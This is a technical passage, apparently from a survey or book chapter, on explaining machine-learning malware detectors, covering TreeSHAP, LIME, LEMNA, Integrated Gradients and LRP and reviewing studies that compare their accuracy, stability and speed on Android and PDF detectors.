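Gain is the total improvement that a feature's splits bring during training. In the disease example, it is the drop in variance. In a forest that sorts apps into two classes, it is usually the drop in Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the labels in a node are. If a share $p$ of the apps in a node is malicious, the node's impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a node with only one class. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of these drops over all the splits that use it, each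 weighted by the number of apps that reach the split.

This measure depends on the order of splits, as path attribution does, which is why cough's gain falls from 800 to 625, below fever's. Permutation importance avoids this problem. It shuffles one feature's values in the test data and measures how much the model's error grows. In model B, it correctly ranks cough above fever.

Impurity importance also favours features with many distinct values. At each node, training tries every threshold and keeps the best. A yes/no feature has one threshold, while a file size with a thousand distinct values has 999, and one of them may separate the training labels well by chance. The importance score includes this chance gain because it is computed from the same training data. Android permissions and function calls are yes/no features, so the bias hardly favours one over another. It matters more for Windows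 detectors, whose inputs mix yes/no features with sizes and counts.

Even without these biases, an impurity ranking describes the forest as a whole, so an individual flagged app may lack the top-ranked feature.

### How TreeSHAP works

With 295 yes/no features, the Shapley formula runs over $2^{295}$ subsets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper, gets the same result without listing them. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its terms' Shapley values, and a forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, so TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and average the results.

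The same reasoning lets us split a tree into its leaves. A tree's output is a sum with one term per leaf, and every term is zero except the one for the leaf that the app reaches. Each term depends only on the features along the path to its leaf. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that features which never affect the output can be dropped without changing the other features' Shapley values. The Shapley values for a leaf at depth ten can therefore be computed from at most ten features, however many the dataset has.

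What remains is to avoid listing the subsets of those ten. Let $v$ be the leaf's value and $d$ the number of different features on its path. For each such feature $j$, let $o_j$ be 1 if the app's own value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away, and let $z_j$ be the share of training apps at that split that go towards the leaf. If only the features in $S$ are known, the leaf contributes this amount to the average output:

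$$v\prod_{j\in S} o_j \prod_{j\notin S} z_j$$

The Shapley formula weights a subset only by its size, so the algorithm needs just one total for each size. Feature $i$'s share from this leaf is

$$\phi_i = v\,(o_i - z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\,c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the coefficient of $t^k$ in the product of $(z_j + o_j t)$ over all the other features on the path. Multiplying out these brackets one at a time produces every total. For a path with ten features, ten totals replace 512 subsets.

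In the two-feature example, the only nonzero leaf has $v = 1$, and both features have $o = 1$ and $z = 0.5$. For "reads contacts", the remaining product is $0.5 + t$, so $c_0 = 0.5$ and $c_1 = 1$. Both sizes have weight ½, so the sum is 0.75. Multiplying by $o_i - z_i = 0.5$ gives 0.375, as before.

TreeSHAP's computing time grows as $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, while the direct method's grows as $TL2^M$, where $M$ is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP draws no random samples, so explaining the same app with the same forest always gives the same list.

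### Exact with respect to what?

The shares $z_j$ in the formula belong to the original, path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. When a node splits on an unknown feature, this version follows both branches and weights each by the share of the node's training apps that took it. It needs no separate baseline data.

The interventional version takes missing values from background apps. Laberge and Pequignot explain it with the same kind of two-feature model and a single background input that has neither feature. Each feature receives 0.5. With several background apps, the algorithm averages the results. If the background contains four apps, one for each combination of the two features, "reads contacts" receives 0.5, 0, 1 and 0, which average to 0.375. Computing time grows with the number of background apps, and the software's documentation recommends using between 100 and 1,000.

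The versions agree here because the two features are independent. When features depend on each other, the path-dependent version can give different explanations for trees that compute the same function. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed such a pair. Call the features A and B. The output is 2.03 without B, 2 with both features and 1 with B alone. Of all inputs, 33% have neither feature, 1% have only A, 27% have only B and 39% have both. One tree splits on A first, the other on B, and the numbers are such that a training algorithm would consider the two almost equally good. For an input with only B, the output is 1, which is 0.74 below the average. The attributions are:

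| Version of TreeSHAP | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on A first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on B first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

For 27% of inputs, the most influential feature therefore depends on which of two equivalent trees training happened to produce. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains a pair of such trees that differ even in the sign of a feature's attribution.

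Lundberg and colleagues designed the path-dependent version to estimate conditional SHAP values. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes its failure to a hidden assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the rest. Filom and colleagues show that, even with very large training sets, the results generally match neither the conditional nor the interventional values. The interventional version depends only on the model's outputs but, as noted earlier, requires the model to score impossible apps.

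*Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026), which explains a forest trained on app permissions, defines missing features in yet another way. It gives a formula in which $v(S)$ is the prediction of a model trained on the features in $S$ alone. TreeSHAP keeps the trained model fixed, so it computes a different quantity. TreeSHAP values are "exact" in that they have no sampling error relative to one chosen definition. An analyst who reports one therefore has to say which version of TreeSHAP produced it and, for the interventional version, which background apps it used.

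### Forests and small networks on the same features

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), Fan, Wei and colleagues compared several explainers on random forests for Android malware and on other classifiers trained on the same features. They used five malware collections from 2010 to 2018 and 10,000 apps from Google's store that no antivirus scanner had flagged. They trained the classifiers on half the apps and tested them on the other half.

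Each app had 295 yes/no features: 259 function calls, 33 permissions and 3 intents. An earlier system, FeatureSmith, had collected these from scientific papers on Android malware, so each has a published link to some behaviour and is easier to interpret than most of Drebin's 545,000 strings. Fan and colleagues removed common advertising and third-party libraries before extracting the calls, so that library code would not influence the results.

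The forest had 100 trees, and the network had three layers of 128 units. The other models were an RBF support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an app by majority vote among the ten most similar training apps. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting malware.

| Malware collection | Malicious apps | Forest | Network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
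|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 1,260 | 0.9772 | 0.9665 | 0.9564 | 0.9258 |
| Drebin | 5,560 | 0.9742 | 0.9670 | 0.9498 | 0.9417 |
| FalDroid | 8,407 | 0.9771 | 0.9754 | 0.9655 | 0.9537 |
| RmvDroid | 9,133 | 0.9715 | 0.9695 | 0.9497 | 0.9418 |
| AMD (sample) | 4,741 | 0.9644 | 0.9653 | 0.9199 | 0.9238 |

The forest came first on four collections and the network on one, mostly by small margins. On RmvDroid, they differed by about 19 of the 9,579 test apps. The forest's lead was clearer at naming an app's malware family, where it beat the network on all five collections by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Fan and colleagues mostly used their software's default settings, so a carefully tuned network might have closed the gap. Still, replacing this forest with a small network would have made the detector's decisions harder to trace without making it noticeably more accurate.

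Later results on hand-made features are similar, though boosted trees have performed better. *DroidTTP* (2025) labels Android apps with the attack techniques they use. With two ways of handling multiple labels, the random forest reached accuracies of 0.892 and 0.900, the neural network 0.897 and 0.902, and the boosted trees 0.942 and 0.955. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues released 14 boosted-tree classifiers as benchmark models, and their malware detector catches 94.48% of malicious files at a 1% false alarm rate. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues made the broader claim that tree models consistently outperform standard deep networks on tabular data whose features are individually meaningful. Their evidence in that paper came from three medical datasets.

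### Five explanations of one verdict

Fan and colleagues applied five query-based explainers to the same forests: LIME, the sampling-based Kernel SHAP, LEMNA, Anchor and LORE. LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models, while Anchor and LORE produce rules. Anchor searches for a short list of conditions that almost always preserves the verdict when the other features change. It uses sampling to estimate whether the conditions preserve the verdict, which logical methods for tree ensembles can prove. LORE generates apps similar to the one being explained, on both sides of the decision boundary, then trains a small decision tree on them and extracts a rule from it.

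For one app that the forest flagged, LIME gave the permission to read text messages a positive weight, SHAP gave it a negative weight, and LEMNA gave it the largest positive weight in its list. Anchor returned seven conditions and LORE returned four, and the two sets shared no features. Five of Anchor's conditions concerned function calls that the app did not make.

To measure agreement across all the test apps, the researchers compared the top $k$ features of each pair of methods, using the Dice coefficient:

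$$\text{sim}(E_1, E_2) = \frac{2\,|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1| + |E_2|}$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Average agreement stayed below 0.3 on every dataset, for every $k$ from 1 to 20. The low agreement is partly due to the lengths of the lists. LORE's detection rules contain about three features, so the coefficient cannot exceed 0.26 when they are compared with a list of 20. But at $k = 5$ the maximum is 0.75, and agreement was still below 0.3.

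The five explanation methods measure different things, so low agreement among them does not prove that any is wrong. For example, a condition that is sufficient for a verdict may not be the feature with the largest average effect. But an analyst who sees only one of the lists cannot tell how much it depends on the choice of method.

### Changing the forest by one tree

Fan and colleagues measured stability as the agreement between explanations of nearly identical models, not between repeated runs on one model. They trained forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, which detected malware about equally well, and explained each forest's decision on every app. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85 for stability. LIME was the most stable method on four of the five detection datasets, though on the Drebin data it reached 0.85 only for lists of more than seven features. Anchor and LORE stayed below 0.6, and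 LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. Retraining a forest of 100 trees with different random seeds gave similar results.

LORE's rules for one app from the GoldDream family show how bad the instability can be. With 99 trees, the rule included the condition that the app does not call sendTextMessage, but with 100 trees it included the opposite condition. Adding a tree to the forest does not change the app's code, so at least one rule misdescribed the app, and an analyst could have discovered this with a text search.

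Some of the measured instability could be legitimate, since two separately trained forests may rely on different features. Fan and colleagues argue against this by showing that the forests' ten most important features, ranked by information gain, were nearly the same, but this is evidence about the forests overall, not about how they treat a particular app. Repeated runs on a single forest would have separated the explainer's randomness from real differences between models. For LORE, they report that two runs differ considerably even with the same model and settings. For SHAP, using TreeSHAP would have removed this randomness.

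They also tested whether apps from the same malware family receive similar explanations. For the FalDroid families and lists of five features, the average similarity of LIME's explanations was 0.840 for two apps that the forest assigned to the same family and 0.229 for two apps assigned to different families. For SHAP, the averages were 0.452 and 0.099. The gap between same-family and different-family similarity varied widely by family for SHAP. It was 0.875 for MobileTx but only 0.097 for Youmi. They treat a small gap as a weakness of the explainer but, as with Drebin's lists, explanations may differ within a family because the apps themselves differ.

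### Do the listed features change the verdict?

Fan and colleagues tested effectiveness by reversing the values of the top $k$ features and checking whether the forest's prediction changed. LIME did best on all the datasets. On the Genome data, reversing the top five features LIME identified changed the prediction for 71% of the malicious apps, and reversing more features changed nearly all predictions. For malware detection, LORE came second, followed by Anchor and SHAP, with LEMNA last. For identifying malware families, SHAP came second.

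This test suits LIME, which is designed to find the features that matter most for inputs close to one app. Shapley values also count a feature's effect when most other features are missing, so a feature can rank high without being able to change the classification on its own. The result is good evidence that LIME finds features the forest is sensitive to near the app, but weaker evidence that LIME divides the score among features better than SHAP, because the test does not measure that.

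Running times differed more than any other result:

| Explainer | Seconds per app, malware detection | Seconds per app, family naming |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.5–1.1 | 0.7–1.6 |
| SHAP (kernel form) | 0.1–4.5 | 2.1–2.8 |
| LEMNA | 2.1–2.6 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Anchor | 51.8–126.7 | 70.5–156.1 |
| LORE | 71.3–167.1 | 79.9–216.4 |

Anchor and LORE took almost two months to process all the datasets, so they are too slow for a system that has to explain thousands of alerts a day.

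The ranking of the explainers was nearly the same for the support vector machine, the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network. LIME and SHAP were much more stable on the support vector machine than on the network, but this may only reflect how much each model changed, not that the support vector machine is easier to explain. The researchers varied the support vector machine's tolerance, the point at which training stops, from 0.0000001 to at most 0.0000004, which leaves the model practically unchanged, whereas they varied the network's number of training rounds from 98 to 101.

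### Newer evidence on tree-based detectors

Since 2020, researchers have found that explanations of tree-based models can be unstable even when they are computed exactly. Mohseni and colleagues extended their experiment on Windows malware by adding up to 100 copies of features to each feature group. In LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, the original features steadily lost 40 to 50% of their SHAP credit. In XGBoost, another such program, the average loss was 38%, but some groups lost more than 80% and others briefly gained. Detection remained equally good. As in their first experiment, some of the shift may be justified, because the trees can use the copies. Either way, an analyst can get different reasons for the same alert from two equally accurate detectors.

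Small changes to the input also change explanations. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested security classifiers with altered inputs and found that TreeSHAP values drifted more for XGBoost than for a random forest. Alterations too weak to change XGBoost's verdict still changed its explanation considerably. The figures come from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which sorts malware by the traces it leaves in memory, handles a sample differently if its explanation is unstable, even when the model is confident about the verdict.

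Explainers agree more when there are fewer features to choose from. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a study of malicious changes to computer chips, found that LIME and SHAP ranked the same three features highest, and that these three were the same for a random forest and XGBoost. But the rankings contain only five features, so two random choices of three would match one time in ten. The order also differed. For the forest, LIME ranked one feature first in 98.5% of cases, while SHAP gave a different feature the largest average value. The study also confirms that TreeSHAP is faster than LIME. TreeSHAP explained 11,392 samples in about 13 seconds, while LIME took 278 seconds.

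Few researchers have compared such explanations with what analysts know about the malware. Fan and colleagues did so informally for three families in the AMD collection, whose creators had analysed samples by hand. One family, Svpeng, locks the phone by drawing a window over everything else, and LIME's list included the permission to draw such windows. The researchers had no annotations for individual apps because, they explain, even experts cannot reliably identify everything a malicious app does. They therefore could not score any single explanation as right or wrong.

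Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, found that little had changed four years later. They knew of only one study in which an expert had evaluated explanations of malware detectors, and it involved a single expert. Only one other study had measured how well generated explanations matched the known behaviour of malware families, and it tested XMal, which is a neural network rather than a random forest. They also point out that any such comparison is difficult because an explainer gives each feature a continuous weight, while annotators usually mark a feature as important or not, and no rule determines whether a weight of 0.6 counts as important.

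*Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) pairs Android apps with experts' reports on their behaviour, and four doctoral-level researchers checked the labels for its newer samples. The paper uses these pairs to test language models. Good reports with a downloadable app are scarce, according to the paper. The pairs could also be used to test whether a forest's top features lead to the behaviour that an expert described. Some features would probably fail this test. In *DroidTTP*, for example, the string forward.gafbposjjimpluxmkwue is among the features with high SHAP values. It may help to recognise particular apps, but an analyst can't learn from it what those apps do.

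## Deep networks on hand-made malware features

A deep network can take the same hand-made features as a support vector machine or a random forest. An analyst can still trace each feature to the file, but tracing the score to the features is harder. Researchers have used two such networks as test cases since 2018. One detects Android malware from Drebin's yes/no features, and the other detects malicious PDF documents from 135 measurements of their structure.

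### Gradients

The simplest internal explainer is the gradient, the list of slopes that Melis and colleagues used for support vector machines. In a network, as with an RBF kernel, the slopes vary from app to app, and an important feature can have a slope of zero.

Suppose a network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if an app sends text messages and $x_2$ is 1 if it reads the contact list. An app that does either or both scores 1, and an app that does neither scores 0. For the app that does both, $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, which is well past the point where the function levels off. A slight change to either feature leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are zero. Multiplying the slopes by the feature values still gives zero. The explanation credits neither feature, although without them the score would be 0.

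*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature version of this example. The paper proposes a rule called sensitivity, which gradients violate: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and receives a different score, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

### Integrated Gradients

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, measures the slopes along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. It moves in a straight line, changing all the features at the same rate, averages each feature's slope over the journey, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

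$$r_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is an app with neither feature. The path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The score's slope with respect to each feature is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5.

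The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the app's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for any network whose score is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Software approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions, because each such proof fixes in advance which methods are allowed. Methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy the same rules and give different answers. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit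 to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

With yes/no features, the straight path has a further drawback: it passes through apps that cannot exist, such as one that half requests a permission. Consider two tiny networks:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

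The networks $g$ and $h$ both output 1 for an app with both features and 0 for every other app, so they agree on every real app. But along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, $g$ starts to rise halfway and $h$ only after two thirds. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the features 0.5 each in $g$, but 0.67 and 0.33 in $h$. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives them 0.5 each in both networks, because it only evaluates inputs where each feature is either present or absent.

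### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed for images, works backwards from the score. It treats the score as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer, then among the units of the layer before, until it reaches the input features. In the common version, called ε-LRP, unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ back in proportion to what each unit $i$ contributed to it:

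$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj} + b_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\cdot)}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the constant that unit $j$ adds. Adding the small number $\epsilon$ with the same sign as the rest of the denominator prevents division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if the constants' shares are included.

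Most modern networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these networks, ε-LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed. ε-LRP therefore has the same blind spot. A ReLU network can compute the first example as $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. For the app with both features, the hidden unit is inactive, so ε-LRP assigns the entire score of 1 to the constant and none to either feature.

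Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection to LRP, showing that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Whether it does depends on the version of LRP. If the rule leaves the constants out of the denominator, both features still get 0 in the network above, but they get 0.5 each in a network that computes the same scores using the formula $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.

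On a linear model, gradient times input, ε-LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all return the same value for each feature, its exact contribution $w_jx_j$.

### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA*, a query-based explainer specifically for security. They argued that LIME's single linear fit can be badly wrong because a network's score may curve sharply even close to the input. They also objected that LIME treats features as independent, when features such as neighbouring bytes of program code act together.

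Like LIME, LEMNA works from the network's scores for randomly altered copies of the input, 500 in their experiments, but it fits several linear models to them at once:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \sum_j |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S \ \text{ for each } k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of linear model $k$, $\beta_k$ its list of coefficients and $\epsilon_k$ random error. The fitting alternates between two steps: it sorts the copies among the $K$ models according to how well each model fits them, and then refits each model to its copies. The explanation consists of the largest coefficients of the one model that best approximates the network near the original input. Because the weights $\pi_k$ are the same for every copy, the weighted average of the models is itself linear, and LEMNA captures curvature only by sorting the copies.

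The condition on the right, called fused lasso, keeps the coefficients of neighbouring features similar. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001 for program code. For PDF features, whose order means little, they set it to 10,000, which practically switches the condition off.

LEMNA was tested on a PDF malware detector, a network with three hidden layers that was trained and tested on 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign documents. Each input was set to 1 if the measurement was not zero, and the network classified 98.64% of the test documents correctly. LEMNA's estimate of the network's score had a typical error of 0.026, against 0.118 for LIME, a ratio of about 4.5. The LEMNA paper describes its errors as an order of magnitude smaller, which is roughly right only for its other task, finding where functions begin in program code. LEMNA also uses six linear models where LIME uses one, so it will usually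 fit more closely whether or not the model it chooses picks out the right features.

Their tests of the features themselves are better evidence. Copying a document's top five features into a random document of the opposite class changed that document's classification in 75% of cases. LIME's features did no better than randomly chosen ones on the PDF detector.

Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the network. For each misclassified document, they made a few new training examples in which the five misleading features had random values, then retrained the network. On 3,000 test documents, missed malware fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. Their description suggests that they made the new examples from the same errors they then counted, so the repair might help less on new documents.

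### Four networks, six explainers, six criteria

In 2020, Warnecke and colleagues published the first broad comparison of these explainers on security systems. They rebuilt four networks, two of which use hand-made features. The Android detector uses Drebin's features, and the PDF detector uses Guo and colleagues' yes/no version of the 135 measurements. Both have two hidden layers of 200 units each. Of the other two networks, one takes an app's bytecode as input and the other takes a program's source code.

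The Android network, trained on three quarters of the original Drebin collection, caught 92.4% of malicious apps, and 92.6% of the apps it flagged were malicious. That is close to the result of Drebin's linear model, though the two thresholds are not comparable. The PDF network caught 99.8% of malicious documents.

They judged each explainer by six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy: the removal test. They summarise it as the area under the curve of the falling score, so lower is better.
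- Sparsity: whether most features receive values close to zero, leaving a short list to read.
- Completeness: whether the method can produce a meaningful explanation for every input. This is unrelated to the sum property of the same name.
- Stability: agreement between repeated runs.
- Efficiency: computing time.
- Robustness: whether an attacker can manipulate the explanation independently of the verdict.

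Based on earlier studies, they rated all six methods as weak on robustness. The table gives the main measurements for the other criteria. The stability columns show the average overlap between the top ten features from three runs.

| Explainer | Removal score, four networks | Removal score, Android features | Removal score, PDF features | Stability, Android features | Stability, PDF features | Seconds per app, Android features |
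|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.206 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.474 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.472 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| SHAP (kernel form) | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 9.1 |

The internal explainers also gave the sparsest explanations. Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP for security systems, and LIME where the network's parameters are unavailable.

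To assess completeness, they examined the altered copies that query-based explainers rely on. If nearly all copies of an app receive the same verdict as the original, a linear fit has nothing to explain. They found that a usable explanation could need as few as 5% of the copies to receive the opposite verdict. On the Android network, 97.1% of malicious apps met this minimum, but only 31% of benign apps did (the appendix gives 24.2% in one place and 32.6% in another). For one benign app, SHAP returned only zeros. On the PDF network, 98.9% of malicious and 73.5% of benign documents met the minimum.

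The gap arises because a few features make an app look malicious, and switching off features can remove them but not add them. The network therefore often classifies the altered copies of a malicious app as benign, but rarely changes its verdict on copies of a benign app. An analyst who only examines alerts will rarely encounter the problem. It matters more to someone investigating why the network missed a malicious app, because they must explain a "benign" verdict.

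### How far the ranking holds

Plain gradients work well on hand-made features. On the Android and PDF networks, they matched LRP almost exactly and came close to Integrated Gradients. Their poor average over the four networks comes entirely from the two that read code. In a network of ReLUs, gradient times input equals LRP, so an analyst gains nothing by running LRP instead. For a feature with the value 1, gradient times input also equals the gradient, which would explain the close match between gradients and LRP if these networks consist of ReLUs.

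The removal test also favours explanations that compare features with zero, because it removes a feature by setting it to zero. Integrated Gradients normally uses zero as its baseline for these features, so the test measures nearly the same thing as the method. The ranking is therefore evidence about explanations relative to an empty file, and it could change if the analyst wanted to know how a file differs from a typical benign one. The zero baseline doesn't explain why Integrated Gradients beat LIME and SHAP, since both also set features to zero.

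Removing features can also produce files unlike any in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score may fall only because the network has never seen such an input. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a faulty model or a faulty explanation, so they argued from axioms instead.

Gradients, LRP and Integrated Gradients have perfect stability scores because they use no random numbers and therefore give the same list every time, whether or not it is faithful. The low scores of the query-based methods are a problem for an analyst, who would see more than half of the top ten features change between runs. The scores are low partly because LIME and LEMNA used only 500 copies per explanation. LIME's fit took only 0.03 seconds per app on the Android network, so it could have used many more copies, which would have reduced the random error.

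The completeness problem may also partly explain why SHAP came last in the removal test. If SHAP returns zeros for a benign app, the "top" features that the test removes are arbitrary.

Guo and colleagues found that LEMNA clearly beat LIME on PDF documents, but Warnecke and colleagues found the reverse on the same collection, with removal scores of 0.405 for LEMNA and 0.257 for LIME (lower is better). The two studies used different networks and different versions of LIME, and Guo and colleagues used six linear models in LEMNA where Warnecke and colleagues used three. The number of models probably does not explain the disagreement, because reducing it from six to four hardly changed Guo and colleagues' results on program code. LIME's advantage is more credible because Warnecke and colleagues invented neither method, and because Fan and colleagues also ranked LEMNA last in their effectiveness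 test for malware detection.

### Explaining a stolen copy

An analyst who can see only a network's outputs can train a second network to imitate it, then apply an explainer that needs access to a network's internals to the copy. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with copies of one, two and three layers. The copies' LRP explanations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original network's on the Android features, and about 55% on the PDF features. The overlap between the copies themselves was higher, at about 85% on the Android features.

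These numbers help answer a question left open by Melis and colleagues' surrogate for a random forest. Even when a surrogate belongs to the same model family as the original, three or four of the ten features it lists can differ from the original's. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that explaining a surrogate is still better than using a query-based method. But they measure similarity to LRP's explanation of the original, which favours any approach that uses LRP.

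### What the explanations exposed

For malicious apps, the Android network's explanations consistently gave high scores to the SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE permissions and to getSimCountryIso, a call that reveals the country of the phone's SIM card. These features fit malware such as FakeInstaller, and both permissions are among the top five features that Drebin's linear model listed for that family. The two kinds of model therefore relied on some of the same evidence when given the same input.

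The explanations for benign apps included touchscreen hardware, the LAUNCHER entry and permission to use the internet, all of which are also common in malicious apps. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the combination was an artefact of the dataset.

They used Integrated Gradients on the PDF network to find the features that most often ranked among the top five. Some are listed below with the percentage of documents in which each is nonzero.

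| Feature | Points towards | Benign documents (%) | Malicious documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| count_javascript (JavaScript elements) | Malicious | 6.0 | 88.0 |
| count_js (JavaScript elements, second marker) | Malicious | 5.2 | 83.4 |
| count_trailer (trailer sections) | Malicious | 89.3 | 97.7 |
| pos_page_avg (average position of pages) | Malicious | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| count_font (fonts) | Benign | 98.4 | 20.8 |
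| title_num (numerals in the title) | Benign | 68.6 | 4.8 |

The JavaScript features make sense because malicious PDFs often use scripts to attack the program that opens them. An analyst can find and read the script, and so trace the decision to the document's behaviour. But the network relies so heavily on these features that an attacker might evade detection by hiding the script. Guo and colleagues had used LEMNA to find such a case, in which the network missed a malicious document because an inserted "ng" in its JavaScript left the JavaScript features at zero. The network also flagged a harmless document because the document contained a script.

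Warnecke and colleagues consider the trailer count an artefact, since almost every PDF has a trailer and its presence has little to do with security. The same applies to count_box_letter, which counts boxes in the American letter format.

The choice of baseline can also put a feature on the list, as it does with pos_page_avg. This feature is 1 in every document, so it cannot help the network distinguish malicious documents from benign ones. Integrated Gradients still gives it credit because the baseline sets every feature to zero, which no real document does. If the baseline were a real PDF, the feature would be 1 in both documents, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ would be zero, and the feature would disappear from the list.

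The same may be partly true of the Android network's explanations for benign apps. Melis and colleagues found that the LAUNCHER entry is nearly as common in malicious apps as in benign ones, so it hardly predicts the verdict. But nearly every app has the entry, and an empty baseline does not. A strange feature in an explanation can therefore result from a flaw in the training data or from an unrealistic baseline. Recomputing the explanation with several real files as baselines would help to tell which.

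### Later tests of the 2020 recommendations

Later studies confirmed that Integrated Gradients does well in removal tests, but cast doubt on whether it is the best choice overall. *False Sense of Security* (2023) tested explainers on four deep networks that recognise machine-generated domain names. Integrated Gradients scored best when the researchers removed features. They measured stability by comparing explanations across networks with different trained weights, because deterministic methods automatically pass a test based on repeated runs. Integrated Gradients was only moderately stable by this measure. The differences between explanations may be legitimate, since several combinations of features may predict the same class equally well.

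Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is your explanation stable?* that deterministic explainers can also give very different explanations for similar inputs. To address this, they add random noise to the input, explain each noisy version, and report a confidence interval for each feature's score. On text classifiers, this made LEMNA more stable and more faithful by their measures.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged the ranking most directly in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, which tested the same kinds of network. They first repeated the removal test and found that removing random features sometimes lowered the score more than removing the top-ranked ones. Among the security networks, this happened with those that read code but not with the PDF network. They still consider the test unsuitable for attack detection, because setting features to zero can make a malicious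 file look normal but rarely makes a normal file look malicious.

Their alternative is to plant a known pattern, or trigger, in the training data. For the PDF network, the trigger was a combination of four features that never occurred together in the original documents, and the network learned to classify malicious documents as benign when they contained it. One test checks whether the trigger features become more prominent in the explanation as the network learns the trigger. Another adds the trigger to a document piece by piece and checks whether the explanation changes accordingly. A third test uses no trigger and compares how much the explanation changes during training with how much the network's error changes. The score for each test is a correlation, with 1 as the best result.

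Plain gradients did best on the PDF network, averaging 0.66 over the three tests. A variant of Integrated Gradients that averages squared values over noisy inputs came second with 0.63. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did poorly here, although it had done well on the same network in the removal test. The variant's squared values have no sign, so an analyst cannot see whether a feature counted towards "malicious" or "benign".

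The new tests also have weaknesses. Correlation measures whether two curves rise together, not how high they rise, so an explainer whose list gradually comes to include one of the four trigger features could score as well as one that finds all four. The results therefore do not show that gradients are the better method for PDF detectors, but they undermine the recommendation to use Integrated Gradients by default.

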